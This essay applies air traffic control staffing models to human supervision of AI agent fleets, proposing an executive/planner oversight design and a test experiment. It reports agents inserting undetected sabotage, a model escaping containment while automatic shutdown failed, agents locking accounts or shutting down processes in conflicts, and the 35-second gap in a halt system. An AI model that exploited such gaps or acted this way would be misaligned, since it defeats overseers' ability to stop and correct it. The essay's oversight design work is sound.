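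Giaritelli (2026), in *Hundreds of air traffic controllers come out against FAA and NATCA*, reports that more than 400 people who identified themselves as FAA controllers warned that the system was at a breaking point. They chose to come forward, so they may not be typical, and we can't tell from their warnings how much risk has increased. The warnings still deserve serious attention because controllers see the tired colleagues and late splits that never lead to a reportable incident.

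Restrictions probably prevent the worst overloads, but we can't tell from the available data whether they keep safety constant. As a better test, the National Academies suggest comparing close calls and other safety measures at facilities near their staffing targets with the same measures at facilities well above or below target. The comparison would have to account for differences in traffic, since the busiest facilities tend to be the most short-staffed. The FAA already collects much of the data needed for this comparison.

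## Dividing a fleet of AI agents among human supervisors

Companies that use many AI agents run short of human attention, much as control centers do. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) is a study of the staff of an AI company that uses its own agents for much of its work. By August 2026, agents in interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour an employee worked, and human attention had become the bottleneck on output.

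If a fleet is too large for one person to oversee, the company has to divide it among several people. From here on, "supervisor" means a person who oversees agents directly, a job closer to a controller's than to an area supervisor's.

### What plays the part of a sector

For agents, the nearest equivalent of a sector is a body of work inside which they can interfere with one another.

| Unit | How agents inside it can interfere | What still crosses the boundary |
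| --- | --- | --- |
| Project | They duplicate or undo each other's work | Code and data shared with other projects |
| Code repository, the store of a program's code and its history | They edit the same file, or rely on code that another agent has changed | Code that other repositories use |
| Set of permissions | One agent deletes or overwrites data that another needs | Requests for actions that the permissions don't allow |
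| Customer | They promise the same client different things | Stock, prices and policies that apply to every customer |

Permissions make the firmest boundary because software can enforce them. An agent with no access to a database can't damage it. But none of these units separates agents as clearly as a sector separates aircraft. An aircraft is in one place at a time, and its label shows where, whereas an agent can change two repositories and a shared database within a minute, so it may be in two supervisors' units at once.

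For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran several coding agents in parallel. Eleven divided the work by file, module or task so that agents would not touch each other's output. Two gave each agent a separate project, and one set no boundaries and sorted out the conflicts afterward. One developer had found that reconciling overlapping work in a single repository took longer than doing the tasks one after another. These developers were dividing work among their own agents, but a company could also assign agents to supervisors by file, module, task or project.

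### The workload equation for agents

The four types of controller task all have counterparts. Background work consists of things like meetings and looking after the tools. Briefing an agent on a new task replaces accepting an aircraft into the sector, and periodic checks replace scanning the traffic. Resolving interference between two agents replaces resolving a conflict. With N agents, the supervisor's workload intensity is:

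G = Gb + τb·N/T + τr·N/P + τi·N(N−1)/(2H)

All the values in this table are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gb | Fraction of time that background work takes | 0.1 |
| τb | Time to brief an agent on a task | 3 minutes |
| T | Length of a task | 2 hours |
| τr | Time for one check | 30 seconds |
| P | Time between checks on one agent | 20 minutes |
| τi | Time to resolve one case of interference | 10 minutes |
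| H | Average time between cases for one pair of agents | 100 hours |

The last term counts pairs of agents. It has N(N−1) where the original has N(N+1), because the number of agents is fixed, unlike the amount of traffic.

Briefing each agent takes 2.5 percent of the supervisor's time, and checking it takes another 2.5 percent. Interference between each pair of agents takes a sixth of one percent, and background work takes 10 percent. If the supervisor can be busy at most 80 percent of the time, the same limit as for controllers, one supervisor can handle 11.9 agents. Briefings and checks then take 59 percent of the supervisor's time, and interference takes 11 percent.

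Suppose a second supervisor takes half the agents. If any two agents can still interfere, and interference between agents in different halves requires both supervisors' attention, each supervisor reaches the limit at about 9.6 agents, for a total of 19.2. Each half then contains about 41 pairs of agents, but another 92 pairs have one agent in each half, so most of the interference each supervisor deals with involves the other's agents. If the agents are instead divided so that those in different halves never interfere, each supervisor can handle 11.9, for a total of 23.7.

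| Arrangement | Agents in total |
| --- | --- |
| One supervisor | 11.9 |
| Two, each task changes supervisor halfway, both attend to interference across the line | 15.1 |
| Two, agents interfere across the line, both attend | 19.2 |
| Two, agents interfere across the line, one attends | 21.0 |
| Two, no interference across the line | 23.7 |

The 15.1 results from dividing the work by stage, with one supervisor overseeing the writing of code, say, and another the testing. Every task then needs a second briefing, just as every flight needs a second handoff when a supervisor cuts a sector across the flow of traffic. The improvement from 19.2 to 21.0 requires one supervisor to understand both agents' work well enough to settle the matter alone. Without that understanding, the arrangement risks the kind of failure that happens at sector boundaries.

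The figure of 23.7 slightly overstates what the second supervisor adds. If the work falls into two separate halves, a supervisor working alone would also face less interference and could handle 12.8 agents instead of 11.9. The second supervisor therefore raises the number of agents that can be handled by 85 percent where the work separates cleanly, compared with 62 percent where it doesn't. The difference grows with more supervisors. Four could handle 47.4 agents in four separate units, but only 30.1 if every agent can interfere with every other.

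### Which of these quantities anyone has measured

Earlier researchers estimated how many robots or drones one operator could oversee by adding up the demands on the operator's time. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) applies a related older framework, Sheridan's account of human supervisory control, to developers and their coding agents. Recent research on agents covers some parts of the time calculation better than others.

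| Quantity | What research has measured |
| --- | --- |
| Length of a task | How long agents work before they stop |
| Briefing time | Apparently nothing |
| Checks | How often people approve, interrupt and miss errors, but not how long each check takes in ordinary work |
| How often agents interfere | How often overlapping code changes conflict, but not how often per hour |
| Time to resolve interference | Apparently nothing |
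| Background work | The share of sessions that people spend on managing agents |
| Highest safe workload | Apparently nothing |

### How many agents people run at once

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers, eight of whom usually ran three sessions at once. Most ran between two and four. The most sessions each developer had ever run at once ranged from three to eight, although one also described sending small, isolated problems to 20 sessions in the cloud.

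The same researchers then ran a controlled experiment with 16 other developers. Each had 20 minutes to complete six small programming tasks, called tickets, with ordinary tools, and 20 minutes to complete six more on a different program with ParallelPilot. This tool plans which tasks can run in parallel and flags agents that are waiting for an answer. The researchers varied the order of the two sessions and which program was paired with which tools.

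| Average per developer | Ordinary tools | ParallelPilot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents they would be comfortable supervising in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |
| Tickets finished per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Noticed when an agent finished or needed them (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |

Every difference except the last was statistically significant. Developers kept up with more agents but did not feel much more able to correct them. They didn't have to review or merge any code, so the experiment left out a large part of a supervisor's work.

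Two or three agents is far below the 11.9 in the invented example, and the main reason is probably that the tasks were shorter, so agents could work alone for less time. Judging by the numbers, an agent spent less than nine minutes on a ticket. With eight-minute tasks and the other invented values unchanged, the equation gives a limit of fewer than two agents, because some agent always needs a briefing.

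That time has been growing. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. People now leave newer models running for hours.

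Running more agents doesn't help much if they spend their time waiting. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports from the study of Anthropic's staff that agents spent 80 percent of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person. At that rate, five sessions do as much work as one that never waits. Some of the waiting is presumably harmless, such as when somebody goes to lunch. It is also hard to decide which agent to answer first. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, quotes an engineer from the study who compared agents to children who raise the same alarm over an unopened juice box as over a bleeding finger.

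### Approvals and interruptions

Experienced users supervise agents differently from new users. In Anthropic's data, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but people who distrust the agent may stop using it, which would leave more trusting users in the experienced group.

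Approving each step is a poor check. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of requests to carry out a single action but rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented. Most single actions are harmless, so the high approval rate proves little by itself. In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

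The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automated check that caught 89 percent of the same commands. Still, low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline over a session, and that decline matters for a fleet because more agents make more requests.

The experiment also shows that an inattentive person adds little to a good automated check. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the software missed. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the software's, they would have caught about 16.

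### Errors that checks miss

A supervisor can't read everything the agents write. According to figures Hochstein takes from Anthropic's study, reading a week of agent output at 250 words a minute would take someone at the company 12 hours in marketing, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance and 424 in engineering and research. An engineer who did nothing but read for 40 hours would get through about 9 percent of that output. At the same speed, the 30-second check in the invented example is long enough to read 125 words.

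So supervisors rely on summaries and spot checks, which miss a lot. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once with an agent that uses a web browser. Among attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical faults, the final result was wrong in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe collections, and ten of twelve comparisons of aquarium ticket prices. Nobody did the tasks one at a time, so we can't tell how much dividing attention contributed to these errors.

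In a later experiment with 12 people, the researchers tried a display that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster, but hardly more accurately. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. In the equation, such a display would shorten the checks and raise the number of agents per supervisor, but supervisors would still miss about the same share of errors.

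Two other experiments support the same conclusion. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes one in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and were confident even though they missed defects that produced no visible failure. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. Long and colleagues cite another, with over 100 developers, in which 94 percent failed to notice sabotage that an agent had put into the code. Even when a monitoring program warned them, 56 percent accepted the sabotaged code.

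People may do better on errors that need their expertise. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) followed one person working with a team of agents through three experiments. The person detected 12, 12 and 26 percent of the agents' errors, often by looking at a plot and seeing that the result made no physical sense, while agents often found problems through code and logs. This division of labor is plausible, though one person is a very small sample.

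Fleets whose agents are right about equally often can still need different amounts of checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76 percent reliability, one needed human review of 39.2 percent of its work and the other 29.6 percent, so a supervisor of the first would have about a third more to review.

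### How often agents interfere

The best evidence on interference comes from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a repository's code. In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) took one pair of agents' pull requests from each repository, both open at the same time, and tried to merge them. The pairs conflicted in 119 of 601 cases (19.8 percent) when the same company's agent had written both, and in 48 of 115 cases (41.7 percent) when two different companies' agents had written them. The second group came from only 122 repositories, which may be busier or messier than the rest, so mixing agents isn't necessarily the cause of the higher rate.

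A related dataset, *AgenticFlict* (2026), puts the share of agents' pull requests that conflict when merged at 27.67 percent.

These rates are per pair or per pull request, but the equation uses a rate per hour. As a rough conversion, suppose each two-hour task ends in one pull request and a fifth of overlapping pairs conflict. Each pair of agents would then interfere about once in ten hours, ten times as often as in the invented example. One supervisor could handle 7.0 agents. Two could handle 14.0 if agents in one supervisor's group never interfered with agents in the other's. If they did, and both supervisors had to attend, two could handle only 9.0, or 29 percent more than one supervisor.

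The true rate could be lower, because pull requests can stay open for days, which gives them longer to conflict than two-hour tasks would have, and because agents can resolve some conflicts without a person. It could also be higher, because Xu and colleagues counted only changes to the same text, not cases where one agent changes what a function requires and another keeps calling it the old way. Those conflicts are harder to spot and probably take longer to fix. They can also span repositories, so a supervisor responsible for a single repository may never see both sides of the conflict.

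### Briefings, background work and the limit

Nobody seems to have timed briefings across real fleets. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. Three minutes of briefing from an expert may therefore keep an agent busy for longer than three minutes from a novice. This is a reason to divide a fleet by subject as well as by which tasks can interfere with each other.

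The closest figure for background work is the share of interactive sessions at Anthropic that went to managing other agents and building tools to watch them. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that this share rose from 10 to 22 percent. The figure counts sessions, not working time, and some of the work it covers grows with the number of agents, so only part of it belongs in the background term.

The 80 percent limit is the value with the least support. It comes from air traffic control, where aircraft keep flying even when the controller isn't watching them. An agent that stops to ask a question can wait, so overloading its supervisor causes delay but doesn't reduce safety. An agent allowed to continue without asking is more like an aircraft. The safe limit for a fleet of such agents may be well below 80 percent, because the supervisor has to notice problems that no agent has raised. Finding that limit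 would take an experiment that gradually increases the number of agents per supervisor, plants errors in the agents' work, and records how many errors the supervisors miss at each fleet size.

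## Tiered oversight of AI agents on the executive and planner model

Giving each supervisor a separate part of the fleet is like splitting a sector. A company could instead put two people in charge of the same agents and divide the duties between them, as executive and planner controllers do. The executive would watch the agents at work, and the planner would deal with tasks before they start.

### What others have proposed and tried

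No published proposal seems to divide the oversight of AI agents in this way, and no company appears to have tried it. Several proposals contain parts of this approach.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, somebody monitors individual outputs and can halt or override them. In systemic oversight, people look at results across many cases and retrain or redesign the system. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. None of these layers covers a planner's main job, deciding which tasks may start and in what order.

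Other proposals concern the executive's decisions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends fixed points at which a person must decide, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Developers can relax these requirements as agents prove reliable. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) calls for rules on when an agent must pause and ask, based on whether the risk of letting it continue outweighs the burden of interrupting someone.

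Long and colleagues come closest to describing the planner's role. They interviewed developers and identified five practices: planning the work, isolating agents from one another, logging what the agents do, observing them, and triaging them, or deciding which needs attention first. Planning and isolating are the planner's work, and observing and triaging are the executive's, but each developer did all five alone.

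*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025) presents a healthcare design in which the tiers are AI agents that check one another's reasoning and call in a clinician under set conditions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) covers only one person supervising agents. Its framework could technically include several people, but it leaves open how they would share responsibility. Sharing responsibility is difficult in any design with two supervisors, so the design below assigns each decision to one person.

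In practice, the trend has been toward more machines per person. US rules require a waiver to fly more than one small drone at a time, but *GURU* (2026) describes military field studies in which one person supervised 100 robots. That person's workload repeatedly passed the overload threshold. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that one researcher directed dozens of AI agents for 11 days while they wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A later team of 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them.

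The design that follows is a new construction. It applies the control-room roles to agents, and the details are invented.

### Who sees, decides and hands on what

| | Executive supervisor | Planner supervisor | Area supervisor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sees | Running agents, their requests, alerts, and the conditions on each task | Tasks due in the next two hours, what each will change, other teams' plans | The load on every position, and who is free |
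| Decides | Whether a risky action goes ahead | Which tasks start, when, and with what permissions | Which positions to open or combine, and how many tasks may run |
| Hands on | Unforeseen clashes and finished work, to the planner | Admitted tasks and their conditions, to the executive | Extra staff and the limit on tasks, to both |

Every task has a written record, like the flight strip on a controller's desk. The record lists what the agent should do, which data and systems it may change, which steps are irreversible, and any agreement with another team. Software grants only the permissions in the record, so an agent that needs anything else has to ask for it.

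Most actions need no approval. The executive approves or rejects only actions that are hard to undo or affect another team, because people who get constant requests soon approve nearly all of them.

Any of the three supervisors can stop any agent immediately, but only the agent's own executive can restart it or give it new instructions. This prevents a repeat of the incident in which two controllers each ordered an avoiding turn and sent the aircraft toward each other.

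For high-risk tasks, the planner also checks the finished work.

### Two agents and one database

Suppose an online shop has a billing team and a shipping team, each with its own agents, executive and planner. At 13:00 the billing team asks for an agent to split the address column of the customer table into street, city and postcode. The change takes five minutes, but any program that still expects a single column will fail afterwards. The shipping team has already scheduled an agent to correct misspelled addresses in the same column from 13:30 to 14:30.

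| Time | What happens | Who acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13:05 | Software finds the customer table in both task records | Billing planner calls shipping planner |
| 13:10 | They agree that the corrections come first, and write into both records that the split may start once the corrections are finished and a backup exists | Both planners |
| 13:15 | The billing agent starts work on a copy, without permission to change the real table | Billing planner admits the task |
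| 14:30 | The agent asks to change the real table, but the corrections are only three quarters done | Billing executive refuses |
| 14:35 | The shipping team needs until 15:00 | Planners agree on the delay |
| 15:00 | The corrections are finished and the backup works | Billing executive approves the change |
| 15:10 | A sample of addresses matches the backup, and the shipping programs still run | Billing planner completes the second check |

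The planners tie the change to an event because each of them could take "after the corrections" to mean something different. The two executives never need to talk to each other.

Now suppose the shipping agent's record says that it will only read addresses, so the planners see no clash, but an old permission still lets it change them. At 13:40, after the billing agent has split the column, the shipping agent's corrections start to fail, and it looks for whatever is blocking it. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese summary of research by Anthropic, reports that more capable agents may escalate by locking accounts or shutting down processes before they find out what they are in conflict with.

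The shipping executive gets an alert and stops both agents instead of leaving them to resolve the problem. The two planners then decide whether to restore the backup. The decision keeps the billing planner away from new tasks for half an hour. The area supervisor lowers the limit on new tasks and, if a qualified person is free, opens a second planner position to handle the queue.

### Forecasting the load

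Area supervisors can only open positions in time if they know what is coming. Control centers have flight plans for this, but nothing as dependable exists for agents. An agent may finish in ten minutes or keep finding more to do all afternoon. Even past runs of the same job can be a poor guide. For example, the second proof of Fermat's theorem took about a tenth of the time of the first, using far more agents, a newer model and 47 ready-made intermediate results.

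However, planners control much of the load because they decide when tasks start. Suppose 12 agents work on tasks that average two hours. About six tasks finish each hour, and the planner has to brief an agent on a new task each time. If tasks finish independently of one another, no more than ten will finish in 96 percent of hours. At three minutes per briefing, the planner can set aside 18 minutes an hour for the six expected briefings and keep another 12 in reserve for up to four more.

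That forecast fails when one event affects every agent. If a shared service goes down, all 12 may ask for help within a minute, and no one could have predicted this from the queue. The company then needs spare people, or most of the agents have to wait.

### Seeing clashes ahead

The Fermat project is the best evidence for planning ahead. According to Martin, early attempts failed because agents lost track of the project. The researcher then moved the agents to a platform that showed which parts depended on which and kept each statement in its own file, so that agents didn't edit the same files. Long and colleagues cite a study of ordinary programming in which better tools for finding dependencies raised the pass rate by 14 percent and roughly halved the time taken.

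But a mathematical proof is unusually easy to divide, whereas an agent sent to fix a bug may find the cause in a part of the program that nobody listed. The task record helps in that case because the agent has to request access to the new part, and the planner can then check it for clashes. The planner can't use the record to detect two changes in different places that contradict each other in meaning.

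Looking for clashes also takes time. With the invented values in the previous section, 12 agents clash about once every hour and a half, and resolving the clashes takes less than seven minutes an hour. A planner who spends more than about a minute per new task looking for clashes will therefore lose time overall, even if they catch every one. With the much higher clash rate estimated from pull requests, resolving clashes among just seven agents takes 21 minutes an hour, which would justify six minutes of checking per task. A planner is therefore worth having mainly where clashes are frequent or where one could do serious damage.

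### Stepping in before the damage

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt any of the company's research models within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works. Monitoring models check other models' reasoning and actions, and either raise an alert or pause the job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which refuses the job's next request for output from its model. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary store of earlier authorizations, which OpenAI is working to speed up. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, it refuses every request until service returns.

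An agent can do a lot in the 35 seconds before the halt. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents that produce 34 to 47 tokens (pieces of words) per second, which comes to at least about 1,200 tokens in that time. A command to delete a table needs fewer than ten. Refusing the next request also doesn't stop a command the database is already running.

People can add much longer delays. In an incident at OpenAI in September 2026, monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand. In a tiered design, whoever acknowledges an alert should therefore have to confirm that the agent has actually stopped. Similarly, under the FAA's midnight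 rule, a controller who gets no acknowledgment has to find out why.

A supervisor can't be quick enough to catch every harmful action in progress, so approval has to come before the agent acts. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) also argues that human control means little if the person arrives after the important change. It lists four requirements: a limit on the agent's authority, a checkpoint matched to the risk, an independent basis for the person's judgment, and a way to make the agent stop. In the database example, the billing agent has to wait for an answer before it touches the real table, so the executive can take five minutes to decide. The stop button is for anything the approval rules failed to cover.

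### Making the second check independent

A planner who admitted a task and wrote its conditions is not an ideal judge of the result, because the planner may share the executive's assumptions and both may rely on a summary that the agent wrote. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. If so, a planner and an executive who oversee agents all day could both get worse at it together.

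Long and colleagues attribute 67 percent of the detection failures in the sabotage experiment mentioned earlier to people barely reviewing the code, 22 percent to plausible cover stories and 11 percent to trust built up through routine. A second person who also barely reviews the code will catch few of the errors the first one missed.

The planner's check therefore needs different evidence. In the example, the planner compares addresses with the backup and runs the shipping programs before reading the agent's report or asking the executive's opinion. For the riskiest work, a planner from another team could do the check. If the executive misses 30 percent of faulty results and the planner catches 70 percent of those, 9 percent of faulty results get past both. If the planner catches only 20 percent, 24 percent get past both. Nobody has measured which catch rate is more realistic, and thorough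 checks take so long that planners could do them for only some tasks.

### Holding work back

Most agents can wait when supervisors are scarce, which gives them a big advantage over aircraft. Companies can also stop work on a large scale when they think it matters. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped all use of its most capable models while it improved its security. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, describes this as the company's second such pause in under three months.

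But a pause after a serious incident is different from leaving 20 agents idle on an ordinary afternoon because a planner is ill. Customers are waiting, and the delay is more obvious than the risk of running the agents without a planner. The FAA faces the same pressure and has often covered shortages with overtime before cutting traffic. Some agents also can't stop safely. An agent stopped halfway through changing a database table may leave it unusable, and customers depend on agents that run live services.

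The limit on tasks should therefore be written down before a shortage, and the software should enforce it. The area supervisor could raise the limit, but would have to record a reason. Planners can also add safe stopping points to long tasks, as long as an immediate stop remains available for emergencies.

### An AI system as planner

AI systems already do some of a planner's work. In the second Fermat run, one lead agent divided the proof into parts and assigned them to 999 helpers, who claimed tasks and shared notes through a database. Anthropic's researchers set these roles and told the lead to divide the work, but gave no other guidance on organizing it. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools, with clear inputs and outputs, but struggle as peers with no clear hierarchy.

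This suggests using one AI planner for several teams, instead of having each team's AI planner negotiate with the others. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested agents in four simulated settings where several users shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Agents that shared a budget did better with a named leader and clearly stated priorities. Blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages helped with group orders. A similar rule could stop an AI planner from admitting a task before it has read what other teams have sent.

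The Fermat run had two advantages that most companies lack. The proof checker Lean could verify every step, so a bad plan would waste time but couldn't produce a false proof. The agents also had no internet access, and software checked every command and file edit before it ran. If an AI planner approves a harmful change to a customer database, there is no equivalent of Lean to automatically reject it.

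There is little evidence from air traffic control on the negotiating part of the job. The assessment in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* covered resolving conflicts and transferring aircraft to the next sector on time. It did not cover coordinating with that sector about aircraft on assigned headings, and instead assumed that the two sectors had already agreed.

An AI planner is also a doubtful second check. 冷眸 reports that agents built on the same model tend to make the same key decisions, so a planner built on that model may well miss the same problems they do. Using a different model for the planner would help somewhat.

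With an AI planner in place, people would still have to do the following:

- Set the priorities between teams, and settle any dispute that would change them.
- Approve actions that nobody can undo, however confident the planner is. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, requests for human review often came with high agent confidence, because the cases were risky rather than unclear.
- Check a sample of the tasks that the planner let through without comment.
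- Plant clashes in the queue from time to time, to see whether the planner finds them.

Sampling is good for finding a planner that is often wrong, but poor at catching a single bad decision. If a person checks a tenth of the admitted tasks and two bad ones get through each day, the person will find the first after about five days on average, when the planner will have already admitted ten.

### Staffing rules from aviation

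The aviation evidence suggests several rules for staffing the three roles.

- Count only people who are free to attend to agents, because a second controller on the roster was no help with the traffic at LaGuardia or Zurich. A team whose agents can do irreversible damage needs an executive, a planner and someone to cover breaks and emergencies.
- Open a position early, while the busy supervisor still has time to brief the new one.
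- Share a planner only between teams that are busy at different times. The thresholds suggested earlier for control centers could decide when a second planner joins and leaves.
- If the alerts, the task records or the stop system fail, stop admitting tasks and return to full pairs. Zurich's daytime rules for lone controllers had a similar condition.

The first two rules have accidents and error reports behind them. The thresholds in the third are only a guess.

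By the FAA's latest assumptions, covering one position around the clock takes 7.3 people, so a team of one executive and one planner would take about 15. Control centers have to staff nights because aircraft fly then. A company can avoid this by limiting its agents overnight to work that somebody can undo in the morning, and holding requests for approval until then.

### An experiment to test the design

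An experiment could compare three ways of supervising two groups of agents in a simulated company that uses copied databases and has no connection to the outside world. A pilot study would set the number of agents so that a single supervisor is busy but can cope.

| Arrangement | People | Division of work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single supervisors | 2 | Each does both jobs for one group |
| Full pairs | 4 | Each group has an executive and a planner |
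| Shared planner | 3 | Each group has an executive, and one planner serves both |

All three would use the same tools, unlike in DLR's experiment, so that any difference comes from the staffing.

Each team of four would work every arrangement for two one-hour sessions, one under normal load and one under abnormal load. In the abnormal sessions, a shared service would fail, causing many agents to ask for help at the same time, and the alerts would stop working for ten minutes. A researcher would play the area supervisor from a script.

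The researchers would plant 12 faults in each run, including clashes between tasks, dangerous requests and wrong results. They would mainly measure the share of faults that take effect before anyone catches them. They would also measure the time from the first sign of trouble to an effective stop, how long agents wait, and the number of tasks finished per person-hour. Executives and planners would each record privately what they had noticed before discussing it. These records would show how often a planner catches what the executive misses, which nobody seems to have measured for controllers either.

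With 24 teams, each arrangement would face 288 faults under each load. If single supervisors miss 30 percent of faults and pairs miss 20 percent, 288 faults is about enough to detect the difference four times out of five, assuming the misses are unrelated. Some will be related, since a distracted team will miss several in a row, but comparing each team's results across arrangements should make up for some of this. Three arrangements can be ordered six ways, so four teams could work each order.

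Twelve faults an hour would keep people more alert than real work does. The researchers should add a few longer runs with a single fault near the end, though these would give only a rough idea of how attention fades.

Judging by the aviation evidence, a shared planner should do nearly as well as full pairs under normal load, but clearly worse when both groups are in trouble at once. If single supervisors catch as many faults as pairs, the second check adds little, and a planner is worth having only if they prevent clashes. A company might then do better to give the planners their own agents to supervise. A fourth arrangement, in which four single supervisors each oversee half a group, would test that directly because it uses as many people as the full pairs.
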